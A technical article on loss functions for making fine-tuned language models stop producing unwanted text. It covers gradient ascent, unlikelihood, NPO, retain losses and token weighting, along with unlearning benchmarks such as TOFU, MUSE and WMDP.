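# Negative-likelihood and margin losses for suppressing unwanted text when fine-tuning language models

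## Training a language model not to produce a given text

Developers often want a language model to stop producing a particular text, such as a home address it memorised from a web page, a chapter of a copyrighted novel, or instructions for making a weapon. They could remove the offending documents from the training data and retrain from scratch, but for a large model that costs too much. Instead they fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training briefly on a small set of examples. The loss function, the quantity that training lowers step by step, determines how those examples change the model. Nearly everyone uses the same loss to make a model produce a text, but researchers have proposed many losses to make it stop, and they disagree about what makes a good one.

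### From scores to a loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model computes, from the tokens so far, one raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose Carmen Montenegro is a novelist who writes historical fiction, and a model can continue "Her genre is" with only three words: "historical", "romance" and "crime". If their logits are 4, 2 and 1, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

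The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This sum is the log-likelihood of the answer. The ordinary prediction loss is its negative, −log p(y | x), averaged over the training examples. For the single word "historical", the loss is −log 0.84, or 0.17. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the text, and the loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives the text probability one.

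The simplest way to suppress a text is to flip that sign and minimise +log p(y | x). This raises the usual loss, so the method is commonly called gradient ascent, and sometimes negative likelihood. In the example, training might lower the logit of "historical" from 4 to 0, which cuts its probability to 0.09. Lowering the logit further to −4 cuts the probability to 0.002. The log-likelihood falls from −0.17 to −2.4 and then to −6.3, and it has no minimum at which training would stop.

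Lowering the probability of "historical" raises the probabilities of the other words. When the logit of "historical" reaches 0, the probability of "romance" has risen from 0.11 to 0.67, although the model was not trained on that word. A developer who only wants the model to stop ranking "historical" first has achieved that once its logit falls below 2. The answer margin measures this directly as the log-probability of the unwanted token minus that of its strongest competitor. Here it equals the difference of their logits, since the softmax denominator cancels, and it falls from 2 to −2 as the logit of "historical" falls to 0.

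### Three settings

Developers use suppression in at least three settings. One is machine unlearning, which aims to undo the influence of particular training data, usually for privacy or copyright reasons. Rules such as the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation create legal pressure to do this.

Safety fine-tuning aims to suppress a kind of behaviour, such as giving helpful answers to harmful requests. Its methods overlap so much with those of unlearning that Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, treat unlearning as "negative alignment", the counterpart of training a model towards helpful answers. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), for example, uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set of harmful prompts, as the material to forget. A safety loss often combines an away term, which lowers the likelihood of a harmful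 answer, with a toward term, which raises the likelihood of a safe one.

In preference training the examples come in pairs, a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, minimises

−(1/β) log σ( β log [p(y_w)/p₀(y_w)] − β log [p(y_l)/p₀(y_l)] )

where p₀ is a fixed reference model, typically the one from which training starts, σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β sets the scale. The losing answer enters with the sign that lowers its likelihood. Reward training does something similar without pairs: the model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and a bad score lowers the likelihood of what the model wrote.

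### What success would look like

Most of the vocabulary comes from unlearning, which has the clearest standard of success. The forget set contains the examples that the model should stop reproducing, and the retain set contains those on which its behaviour should not change. The retrained reference is a model trained on the retain set alone. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define the task as minimising the difference between the model's output distribution and that of the retrained reference.

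Under this definition, too much suppression is a failure, as is too little. A model that never read about Carmen Montenegro would still give "historical" a fair probability, because it is a common genre, so the target is above zero. The definition needs a reference model for comparison, but Qiu and colleagues point out that large models generally have none, since nobody can afford the retraining and outside auditors cannot access the data. They use a looser goal instead, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set while preserving everything else. This goal does not define a right amount of suppression, so pushing harder looks harmless as long as performance on the retain set does not drop. Safety fine-tuning is mostly in this position too, as few developers would want a harmful answer to keep whatever probability it had in some cleaner model.

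### TOFU and MUSE

Researchers get around the missing reference by training the model on the unwanted data themselves. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, including Montenegro, with 20 question-answer pairs each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs, so that the models could answer most of the questions. The task is then to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10%). Because the authors are invented, the models can't have learned about them in earlier training, so fine-tuning a second copy on only the remaining authors gives a retrained reference and takes little compute.

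TOFU has two scores. One of them, model utility, measures how well the model keeps the knowledge it should retain, using questions about the retained authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. For each of these three sets, Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the right answer, the overlap between that answer and the model's own, and a truth ratio. Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so a single one near zero makes the whole score low.

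Forget quality depends only on the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, the truth ratio is the average probability of five false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the true answer, with all probabilities adjusted for length. "Her genre is romance" would be one of the false answers. A model that has learned the fact gives a low ratio. The evaluators compute the ratios over the whole forget set for both the model being tested and the retrained reference, then compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose p-value is the score. A high p-value means that the test does not detect a difference between the models. The p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹ when the reference was compared with a Llama-2-7B trained on all 200 authors.

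The score is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions, which ranges from 40 for the smallest forget set to 400 for the largest, and values from different forget sets are not on one scale. The score also falls if training goes too far. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports runs in which forget quality reached its ceiling and then got worse with further updates. The definition of unlearning requires this, but it means that a low score can come from too much suppression as well as too little. TOFU also tests models on the same questions used in training, which may inflate the results, so *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a common toolkit for these benchmarks, adds paraphrased questions.

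*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and sets six criteria. Three serve the owner of the data: the model should not continue passages word for word, answer questions about their content, or reveal that it was trained on them. The other three serve the developer, who wants the model to keep its other abilities and the method to cope with large forget sets and repeated requests.

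The privacy criterion matters most when choosing a loss. An outsider can often guess whether a text was in the training data from the model's prediction loss on it, because a low loss suggests that the model was trained on it. Suppression raises that loss, but if it raises it too little, the text still looks like training data, and if it raises it far above the loss on comparable unseen text, it looks as though somebody tried to erase the text. MUSE scores privacy by comparing how well such guesses work on the unlearned model with how well they work on the retrained one. Of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tried, only one avoided severe leakage.

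TOFU and MUSE are still in daily use. *K-Bench* (2026) lists them with WMDP as the field's three dominant benchmarks, but criticizes all three for observing a model through a single output channel. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains that WMDP differs from the other two because the test model is not fine-tuned on the hazardous material beforehand, so any knowledge it has of that material comes from its general training. This is closer to a real safety problem, but the evaluator can't produce a retrained reference model without a lot of compute.

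### The relearning test

All these scores describe the unlearned model without further training. In a relearning test, the evaluator first fine-tunes the model on a few of the forgotten examples, then measures how much of the rest it recovers. If training on twenty question-answer pairs restores hundreds of others, the model presumably still held them in some form and had only stopped producing them. Ren and colleagues call this suppression, as opposed to removal, and argue that a deletion request under privacy law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge.

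Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, ran the twenty-example version of the relearning test on TOFU against fourteen published methods, and substantial parts of the held-out answers returned in every case. An attacker may not need the forgotten text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models recovering it after fine-tuning on questions about other people, as long as the questions had the same form as the forgotten ones. The test is harsh, and whether a developer should care depends on who can fine-tune the model, which anyone can do if the weights are openly released.

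### Early work, 2019 to 2024

One of the first uses of these losses was to stop chatbots from giving malicious replies such as "you have no money", rather than to protect privacy. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) minimised the expected rate of bad replies. The gradient of that rate is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the bad replies the model samples, so minimising it amounts to gradient ascent on the usual training loss for those replies. For each of 500 malicious sentences, they searched for a prompt that made the model likely to say it, then lowered the sentence's log-likelihood until the prompt no longer worked. On a data set of technical support chats, the share of sentences for which the search succeeded fell from 16.4% to zero, and from 12.6% to 2% for similar sentences outside the training list, with hardly any loss in general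 prediction.

Early trials by He and Glass showed that the negative updates had to run alongside ordinary training on good replies. The updates also made frequent words in the malicious sentences, such as "you" and "are", less likely in every context, so He and Glass exempted the most common ones.

A few months later, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) addressed repetition in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. When their baseline model always chose its likeliest next word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. They penalised each repeated token of probability p with the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), which cannot fall below zero. Repeats dropped to about 6%, while perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. In *Joint Repetition Suppression and Content Moderation of Large Language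 Models*, Zhang, Sokolov and colleagues (2023) applied the same loss to a blocklist of offensive phrases. The effect was weaker, with the number of outputs containing a listed phrase falling from 119 to 84.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) introduced gradient ascent as a way to protect privacy in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They applied it to 200-token passages that GPT-Neo models had memorised, and stopped once the model reproduced them no better than text outside its training data. After forgetting 32 passages, the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, kept almost all of its average accuracy on nine benchmarks (52.3% before, 51.9% after). The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, fell from 9.4 to 2.6 on dialogue tasks. Forgetting 128 passages at once hurt models of every size, but forgetting them in four batches of 32 did almost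 no harm.

The early successes with gradient ascent all used a check outside the loss to end training. Maini and colleagues instead ran gradient ascent and three variants for a fixed five passes over the TOFU forget set. One variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set. Some models were writing gibberish after two passes, and none of the four methods produced a usable model that matched the reference. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, named this failure catastrophic collapse and attributed it to the way gradient ascent diverges.

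### Four positions

Researchers have responded to this collapse in four ways. Some keep gradient ascent but limit it by also training on a retain set, taking small steps and stopping early. Others replace it with a saturating loss, such as unlikelihood or negative preference optimization (NPO), whose gradient fades to zero as the unwanted token becomes improbable. A third group uses a hinge loss, whose gradient stays at full strength until the unwanted token trails the most likely alternative by a set margin, and is zero from then on. A fourth group objects that these methods don't specify what the model should write instead, and trains it towards a stated replacement, such as a refusal. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) proposes training towards the model's original probabilities with the unwanted token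 removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one.

Experiments can settle much of the disagreement. They can test whether the model is damaged mainly because the negative-likelihood loss has no minimum, or mainly because of the step size and the lack of retain data. They can also test whether a loss that fades or stops does so too early, leaving the text recoverable with twenty examples. It is also unclear how much it matters where the freed probability goes, and whether findings from unlearning apply to safety fine-tuning and preference training, where there is usually no retrained reference model for judging how much suppression is enough.

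## Why a negated likelihood loss has no minimum

Gradient ascent minimises log p, where p is the probability of the unwanted text, and log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. That alone doesn't explain why models break, since log p stays finite over a run of a hundred steps. The size of the gradient at each step matters more, and it follows from a short calculation.

### The push on each logit

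Take a single position in the text and call the unwanted token u. The softmax gives

log p_u = z_u − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to any logit zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. So the gradient of the loss is

∂ log p_u / ∂z_u = 1 − p_u

∂ log p_u / ∂zⱼ = −pⱼ for every other token j

Gradient descent lowers the unwanted token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_u, where p_u is that token's probability, and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. The gradients sum to zero, so the increases together equal the decrease.

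Ordinary training uses the same gradient with the opposite sign. It raises the logit of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the gradient shrinks as p approaches one and training settles. Gradient ascent lowers the logit in the same proportion, so its gradient is smallest while the model has the text memorised and largest when p is near zero. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes gradient ascent as little more than reversing the sign of the learning rate, without the convergence guarantees of minimising a well-defined loss.

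Suppose a model gives the unwanted token a probability of 0.90, the runner-up 0.06 and one other token 0.04. The gradients of the negated likelihood loss on their logits are 0.10, −0.06 and −0.04. When the unwanted token's probability has fallen to 0.001, the gradient on its logit is 0.999, about ten times its starting value.

The table shows this example over 13 steps of gradient descent with a step size of one, treating the three logits as free parameters.

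| Steps | Unwanted | Runner-up | Other | Gradient on unwanted logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.10 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.806 | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.19 | 1.89 |
| 8 | 0.394 | 0.429 | 0.177 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| 9 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.195 | 0.80 | −1.12 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.774 | 0.165 | 0.94 | −2.53 |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.9997 | −8.06 |

After eight steps, the unwanted token is no longer the most likely one, but its log-likelihood has fallen by only 0.8. The next five steps lower it by more than 7. After that, each step lowers it by nearly 2, because the unwanted token's logit drops by about one and the runner-up's rises by about one. At step 100 the answer margin is around −180. The unwanted token practically never appears in the model's output at step 13 or step 100, so a reader could not tell the two apart.

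In a real model, the logits can't change independently because they depend on weights that also produce the predictions for every other text. Later steps keep changing those shared weights even when further suppression brings no benefit. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed NPO, show this continued movement for a linear classifier. Once the model has stopped predicting an example's label, the gradient on that label's weights is approximately the input vector, so each step moves the weights by about the same amount. For logistic regression, they prove that the distance the weights move grows in proportion to the number of steps.

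A forget set makes this problem worse because its texts don't all become unlikely at the same time. If one token in a batch still has probability 0.90 and another has fallen to 0.001, the loss pushes the second down about ten times as hard, even though only the first still needs suppressing. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* similarly criticizes gradient ascent for continuing to update every sequence in the forget set, although each needs a different number of updates.

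### Which gradient explodes

Some accounts give a different reason for the instability. The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, which is 1.1 when p is 0.90 and 1,000 when p is 0.001. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, for example, call this a gradient explosion. The derivative is correct, but training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. It adjusts weights, which change the logits, which in turn change the probabilities through the softmax. That last step contributes a factor of its own:

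∂p_u / ∂z_u = p_u (1 − p_u)

This factor shrinks as fast as 1/p_u grows, so multiplying the two gives 1 − p_u again. When p_u is 0.001, the product is 1,000 × 0.000999 = 0.999. The appendix of *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) includes the same cancellation in its derivation of the ordinary loss's gradient. Standard software also avoids numerical overflow because it computes log-probabilities directly from the logits and never computes 1/p.

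The gradient on the unwanted logit therefore never exceeds one. The loss does harm because it keeps pushing that logit down for as long as training continues, not because the push becomes very large. Capping the gradient's size might be enough if gradients exploded, but it would not stop a persistent push of 0.999.

The bound applies only to the gradient on the logits, so the gradient on the weights can still grow. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of fully connected layers. A softmax produces a probability near zero only if the gap between two logits is large, so the logits must grow without limit as the loss diverges. The logits are the product of the last layer's weights and that layer's inputs. If the inputs stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. If the inputs are unbounded, the gradient on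 the weights becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because it is the product of those inputs and the logit gradient, which stays away from zero. A large weight gradient is therefore a possible result of the drift, not its cause.

A loss can lack a lower bound and still have a gradient that shrinks toward zero. The loss −√(−log p), for instance, falls without limit as p approaches zero, but its gradient on the unwanted logit shrinks. When p reaches e⁻¹⁰⁰, that gradient is 0.05, while for log p it is still 1. A loss can also have a lower bound without having a minimum. The ordinary loss −log p is bounded below by zero, which no finite logits can reach, but this causes little trouble because the gradient shrinks as the loss approaches zero.

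### Where the freed probability goes

When the unwanted token loses probability, the other tokens gain the same amount in total. The loss doesn't specify which ones gain, but the logit gradient determines this. Each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so in the example the runner-up gets a push of 0.06 and the other token gets 0.04. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* criticises gradient ascent for "gradient spread", meaning that it raises the scores of all the other tokens in a large vocabulary. All their logits do rise, but a token with a probability of one in a million gets a push of only one millionth. When the model is confident, nearly all of the push goes to a handful of likely alternatives.

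A rising logit doesn't guarantee a rising probability, since other logits may rise faster. A token's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change over all the logits. For a small step of size η, this works out for an alternative i as

change in log pᵢ ≈ η [ pᵢ − (S − p_u(1 − p_u)) ]

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens except u. An alternative gains only if its probability exceeds the threshold in the inner brackets. At the start of the example the threshold is negative, so both alternatives gain. After nine steps it has risen to 0.25. The runner-up, at 0.61, clears it easily, but the other token, at 0.195, doesn't, and its probability starts to fall. By step 13 it is at 0.021, about half of what it had before training, although gradient ascent raised its logit at every single step.

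Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. They analyse one step of gradient ascent on a linear output layer with fixed features, and prove that the unwanted token's probability falls and its most likely alternative's rises. The other changes are tendencies that depend on the starting distribution. If it is flat, all the alternatives gain equally, but if it is peaked, likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose. In the extreme case, every token except the top alternative loses probability. The effect is strongest when the unwanted token was already improbable, because it has little probability to lose and the top token's gain has to come from the others.

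In a small simulation, the effect of suppressing a class depended strongly on its initial probability. The classifier had 50 classes, with most of the probability on classes 5 to 11, and took a single large ascent step to suppress one of them. When that was class 11, the likeliest, its probability moved mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the unlikely classes barely changed. When it was class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, the probability of class 11 rose sharply and that of every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary is many times larger.

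Ren and Sutherland looked for evidence in language models trained with DPO. Researchers had already noticed that long DPO runs make the winning answers less likely, along with the losing ones. Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of answer during training, including paraphrases and answers to unrelated questions, and found that nearly all of them became less likely. The probability had moved to whichever token the model already ranked first at each position. Over eight passes through the data, the summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63. A model's top token isn't necessarily a good continuation, and they suggest that such a peaked distribution makes repeated phrases more likely. This would fit the repetitive gibberish that collapsed models produce, although they didn't test it on unlearning.

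They tested this mechanism by making the losing answers more probable before DPO, which should weaken the squeeze if it is worst for improbable answers. They first fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on both winning and losing answers, instead of only the winning ones as is usual. During DPO, other answers then lost probability more slowly, and the top tokens gained less. After four passes of DPO, GPT-3.5 preferred this model's replies to the baseline's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude 3 Haiku did in 60%. This is fairly good evidence that the squeeze harms the model's replies, though the extra fine-tuning may have helped in other ways too.

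Unlearning usually starts in the milder case, because a memorised text has a high probability. The first steps in the table raise the probability of both alternatives. Later steps, after the token has become improbable, remove probability from the rest of the distribution.

The analysis covers one step at one position, with no other training, and it may not predict where a long run ends up. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, checked this by measuring, at earlier checkpoints, whether the suppressing part of the loss was moving the model towards the answers it gave once fully trained. With NPO, which trains only on unwanted text, it did so throughout training on TOFU. With DPO, they found no clear sign of this on prompts like those in the training data, and on other prompts it appeared only late in training. In two reinforcement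 learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the suppressing part mostly offset the part that made good answers more likely. So the squeezing effect is a reasonable guide to a loss that only suppresses text, but it is less reliable when the loss also trains the model on something else.

### Why a retain loss may not restore a minimum

Researchers use gradient difference in the hope that excessive suppression will raise the retain loss and the two terms will balance. Whether they balance depends on how much the model's internal processing of the two sets of text overlaps.

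The simplest case is again a linear output layer, where the model multiplies a vector of features x by a weight matrix to get the logits. One ascent step on a forget input x_f subtracts η(1 − p_u)x_f from the unwanted token's weights. On a retain input x_r, this changes the same token's logit by

−η (1 − p_u) (x_f · x_r)

The size of the dot product depends on how many features the two inputs share. If it is zero for every retain input, the retain loss stays the same no matter how far the suppression goes. The forget term still falls without limit, so the sum of the two does too.

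Some overlap does not necessarily help either. If no weighted sum of the retain inputs reproduces x_f exactly, part of x_f lies outside the space they span. Training can move the weights along that part alone, and the retain loss again stays constant. Ren and Sutherland's analysis gives a version of this for deep networks, at least for a single small step. When a model trains on one text, the change in its prediction for another contains a factor that measures how similar its gradients are on the two texts. If that factor is zero, training on either text leaves the prediction for the other unchanged.

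If the forget and retain texts share no features, suppressing the forget texts indefinitely doesn't hurt the retain set. It damages texts that resemble the forget set but that the developer didn't think to include in the retain set, and the retain loss doesn't show this damage. In a deep network, the features also change during training, so texts that start out unrelated may become related.

The content of the retain texts also matters. Suppose the unwanted answer to "Her genre is" is again "historical". A retain text with a nearly identical prompt and the answer "romance" does not counteract the forget term, because its loss also falls when "historical" becomes less likely. Retain texts counteract the forget term when "historical" is the answer to a similar prompt, such as a question about another author in the same genre. If the retain text has exactly the same prompt and answer as the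 forget text, the total loss is −(1 − ρ) log p, where p is the probability of that answer and ρ is the weight on the forget term. This loss still has no minimum when ρ is above one. When ρ is below one, the minimum is at p = 1, where the model always gives the unwanted answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested a case in between. They drew 200 forget points and 1,000 retain points from two clouds in 16 dimensions, with centres eight standard deviations apart, and trained a small classifier with fixed random features. They chose the learning rate to keep gradient ascent stable over 2,000 steps. Both with and without a retain loss, gradient ascent came close to the retrained reference on the forget data, but its predictions on the retain data then drifted further and further from the reference. The two sets overlapped enough for training on one to damage predictions on the other, and the retain loss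 didn't prevent that damage.

Results on language models are mixed. Garg and colleagues found that model weights still grew excessively under gradient difference, mainly in the feedforward layers, and *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* reports that performance deteriorates as updates continue. But Yin and colleagues describe gradient difference as converging to a point where its two terms balance. They left plain gradient ascent out of their comparison of fourteen methods because it never converges. Its loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps, and model utility was zero at the checkpoint they evaluated. These findings are compatible because the balance depends on how much the forget and retain sets overlap and how the two terms are weighted.

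Training can converge without achieving the developer's goal. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) studies forget and retain sets that are statistically related, as they normally are when a developer removes a random part of the data. In logistic regression, combined ascent and descent can then converge to a solution that is further from the retrained reference than the original model was. Closely related retain data may counteract the ascent in a way that unrelated data do not, but the two won't necessarily balance at the solution the developer wants.

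### Weight decay, gradient clipping and a finite number of steps

Real training runs include several features that the derivation leaves out, and one of them does technically restore a minimum. Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. In a linear output layer, log p falls at most in proportion to the size of the weights, while the penalty grows with their square, so the penalty eventually wins and the total has a minimum for any positive λ. (With squared error instead of log-likelihood, the forget term falls as fast as the penalty rises, and Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive the exact condition under which a minimum exists.)

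Weight decay gives the loss a minimum, but it is too far away to be useful. For a single forget input with a feature vector of length one and λ = 0.01, the loss gradient on a logit has magnitude at most one, and weight decay opposes it with λ times the logit. The two balance when the unwanted token's logit is near −100 and the runner-up's is near +100. The answer margin is then about −200, and the unwanted token has a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷.

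In practice the run would end long before that. For their TOFU experiments, Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, a common optimiser, with a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00001. AdamW multiplies these two numbers, so each step shrinks the weights by at most one part in ten million. Unlearning 10% of the authors took around 125 steps, over which weight decay would have shrunk the weights by about a thousandth of a percent, which could have had hardly any restraining effect.

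Gradient clipping scales down the gradient whenever its overall length exceeds a set limit. This protects against a single destructive step, which can happen if the inputs to a layer have grown large. With plain gradient descent, it also ensures that after T steps with learning rate η and limit c, the weights have moved by at most ηcT. But clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, so the weights move the same way more slowly, and the loss still has no minimum. Clipping has even less effect with Adam-type optimisers, because they already divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a constant rescaling cancels out.

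In practice, training doesn't diverge because it stops after a finite number of steps, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge about their own theorem. The learning rate and the number of steps, rather than the loss, therefore determine the final amount of suppression. In the three-token example, the unwanted token is at 0.39 after eight steps and 0.0003 after thirteen, and the loss is lower at step 13.

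A developer could stop gradient ascent at the right moment if they knew when that was. Zhang and colleagues found that on the smallest TOFU forget set, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then declined drastically, with or without a retain loss. They found no pattern across cases in when to stop.

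## The case for gradient ascent with restraints

Defenders of gradient ascent think the training procedure, not the loss, should deal with the missing minimum, since training always ends. They regard the steady gradient as the method's main strength because it keeps lowering a token's logit after the token has become unlikely. A token with a probability of 0.001 will still appear occasionally across thousands of answers, and an attacker may need only a little fine-tuning to bring it back. Lowering its logit further should increase the fine-tuning required. Gradient ascent also acts directly on the text the developer wants to remove, without a substitute answer or a second model for comparison. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), which analyses the gradients of many unlearning losses, concludes that objectives built on gradient ascent remain promising.

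### Stopping early

The cheapest restraint is to end training at the right step. Jang and colleagues' rule ends it at the first step t for which

M(forget set, θₜ) ≤ M(unseen text, θ₀)

where M is a score for memorisation and θₜ are the weights at step t. This rule doesn't need a retrained reference. A cruder way is to fix the number of passes over the forget set in advance.

*LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tracks the effects of unlearning over ten passes of training. Its forget set contains invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as Social Security numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Under gradient ascent, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model lost the ability to continue these documents or answer questions about them, and the same happened on the retain set. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell more than under any other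 method. But gradient ascent was the fastest at defeating an attack that uses the prediction loss to guess whether a text was in the training data. The attack's success fell to chance level, whereas it stayed high after ten passes of NPO. Gradient ascent evidently suppresses the forget set, but its effects are hard to limit to that set.

### Training on retained text at the same time

Gradient difference minimises

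log p(y_f | x_f) − λ log p(y_r | x_r)

where f marks an example from the forget set, r one from the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the retained text. A common alternative replaces the second term with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on retained text have moved from those of the original model p₀:

log p(y_f | x_f) + λ Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x_r, y_r up to t) ‖ p(· | x_r, y_r up to t) )

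Gradient difference pushes the probability of each correct retained token towards one, while the KL penalty pulls it back towards the original model's value. Suppose the original model gave a token a probability of 0.7, and ascent has cut it to 0.5. With λ = 1, gradient difference raises the token's logit with a push of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the KL penalty with a push of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Once the probability is back at 0.7, the KL penalty stops pushing, but gradient difference continues. Gradient difference therefore resists damage more strongly, although it also makes the model memorise the retain set. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* favours the KL penalty, but in the tests by Ramakrishna and colleagues, MMLU scores fell further with the KL penalty than with gradient difference.

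Either penalty can prevent outright collapse. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for making OPT-2.7B, a small model, forget passages from a Harry Potter book. Gradient ascent alone raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16 to about 10⁷¹, while adding either penalty kept it near 16.

On the much larger forget sets of MUSE, adding a retain loss preserved little of the model's retained knowledge. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) found that gradient ascent reduced the score for this knowledge to zero, and that adding a retain loss raised it only to 5.9 on the news articles and 3.7 on the books, compared with 54.6 and 69.4 for the original models. Combining the same retain loss with NPO gave scores of 42.4 and 10.6. According to *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*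 (2025), the ascent term tends to dominate the updates in gradient difference. The logit gradients would suggest this too, since the push from the retain loss shrinks as the model fits the retained text, while the push from the forget term doesn't.

Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, correct this imbalance at every step. Let g_F and g_R be the gradients of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget and retain sets. Each update then moves the weights against

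c g_R − (1 − c) g_F

With c = 0 this is gradient ascent, and with a fixed c between zero and one it is gradient difference. Normalised gradient difference recalculates c so that both parts have the same length, which gives, up to a scale factor,

d = g_R / ‖g_R‖ − g_F / ‖g_F‖

Let φ be the angle between the retain gradient g_R and the forget gradient g_F, and let d = g_R/‖g_R‖ − g_F/‖g_F‖. The dot product of d with g_R is ‖g_R‖(1 − cos φ), and with g_F it is −‖g_F‖(1 − cos φ). A small enough step against d therefore lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless the two gradients point in the same direction. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* proves this and pairs the method with an adaptive learning rate. For larger steps, the proof needs a condition on the curvature of both losses, which may not hold in deep networks. When the retain and forget sets are very similar, φ is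 small and each step changes both losses only slightly. The forget part of the update has length one however improbable the forget text has become, so someone still has to decide when to stop training.

### Weighting and selecting tokens

Other restraints act inside the forget set. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* proposes weighted gradient ascent, which minimises

Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with wₜ = p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)^α

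If training treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, the gradient on the unwanted token's logit has magnitude p^α(1 − p). For α = 1, this is 0.09 at a probability of 0.90, 0.25 at 0.50, and 0.001 at 0.001. The effect resembles early stopping applied to each token separately, since training nearly stops pushing down tokens that are already improbable while it continues to suppress the others.

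The weight also turns gradient ascent into a saturating loss, which removes some of the lasting pressure that defenders of gradient ascent value. The amount removed depends on α. With α = 0.1, a token with probability 0.001 still gets a push of 0.5. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes these token-level weights as more effective than NPO, which weights each example as a whole.

Zhou and colleagues instead select which tokens to suppress. In the answer "Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction", only "historical" may need to go, while "writes" and "fiction" are ordinary English that the model needs elsewhere. They split each answer into unwanted words U and general words G in one of two ways. One is to ask ChatGPT. The other is to hide each word in turn and have DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it from the question and the rest of the answer. A word that DistilBERT guesses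 correctly counts as general. Applied to gradient ascent, selection restricts the loss to the unwanted words, and a further term can protect the rest:

Σ log p(yₜ) over t in U − Σ log p(yₜ) over t in G

He and Glass had exempted common words from their negative updates for the same reason. The protective term seems to matter, because when Zhou and colleagues only left the general words out of NPO's loss, the model's prediction loss on those words still rose. It stayed low when they trained the model on those words. The general words are in effect a retain set taken from the forget set, so they overlap with the unwanted text far more than a separate collection would.

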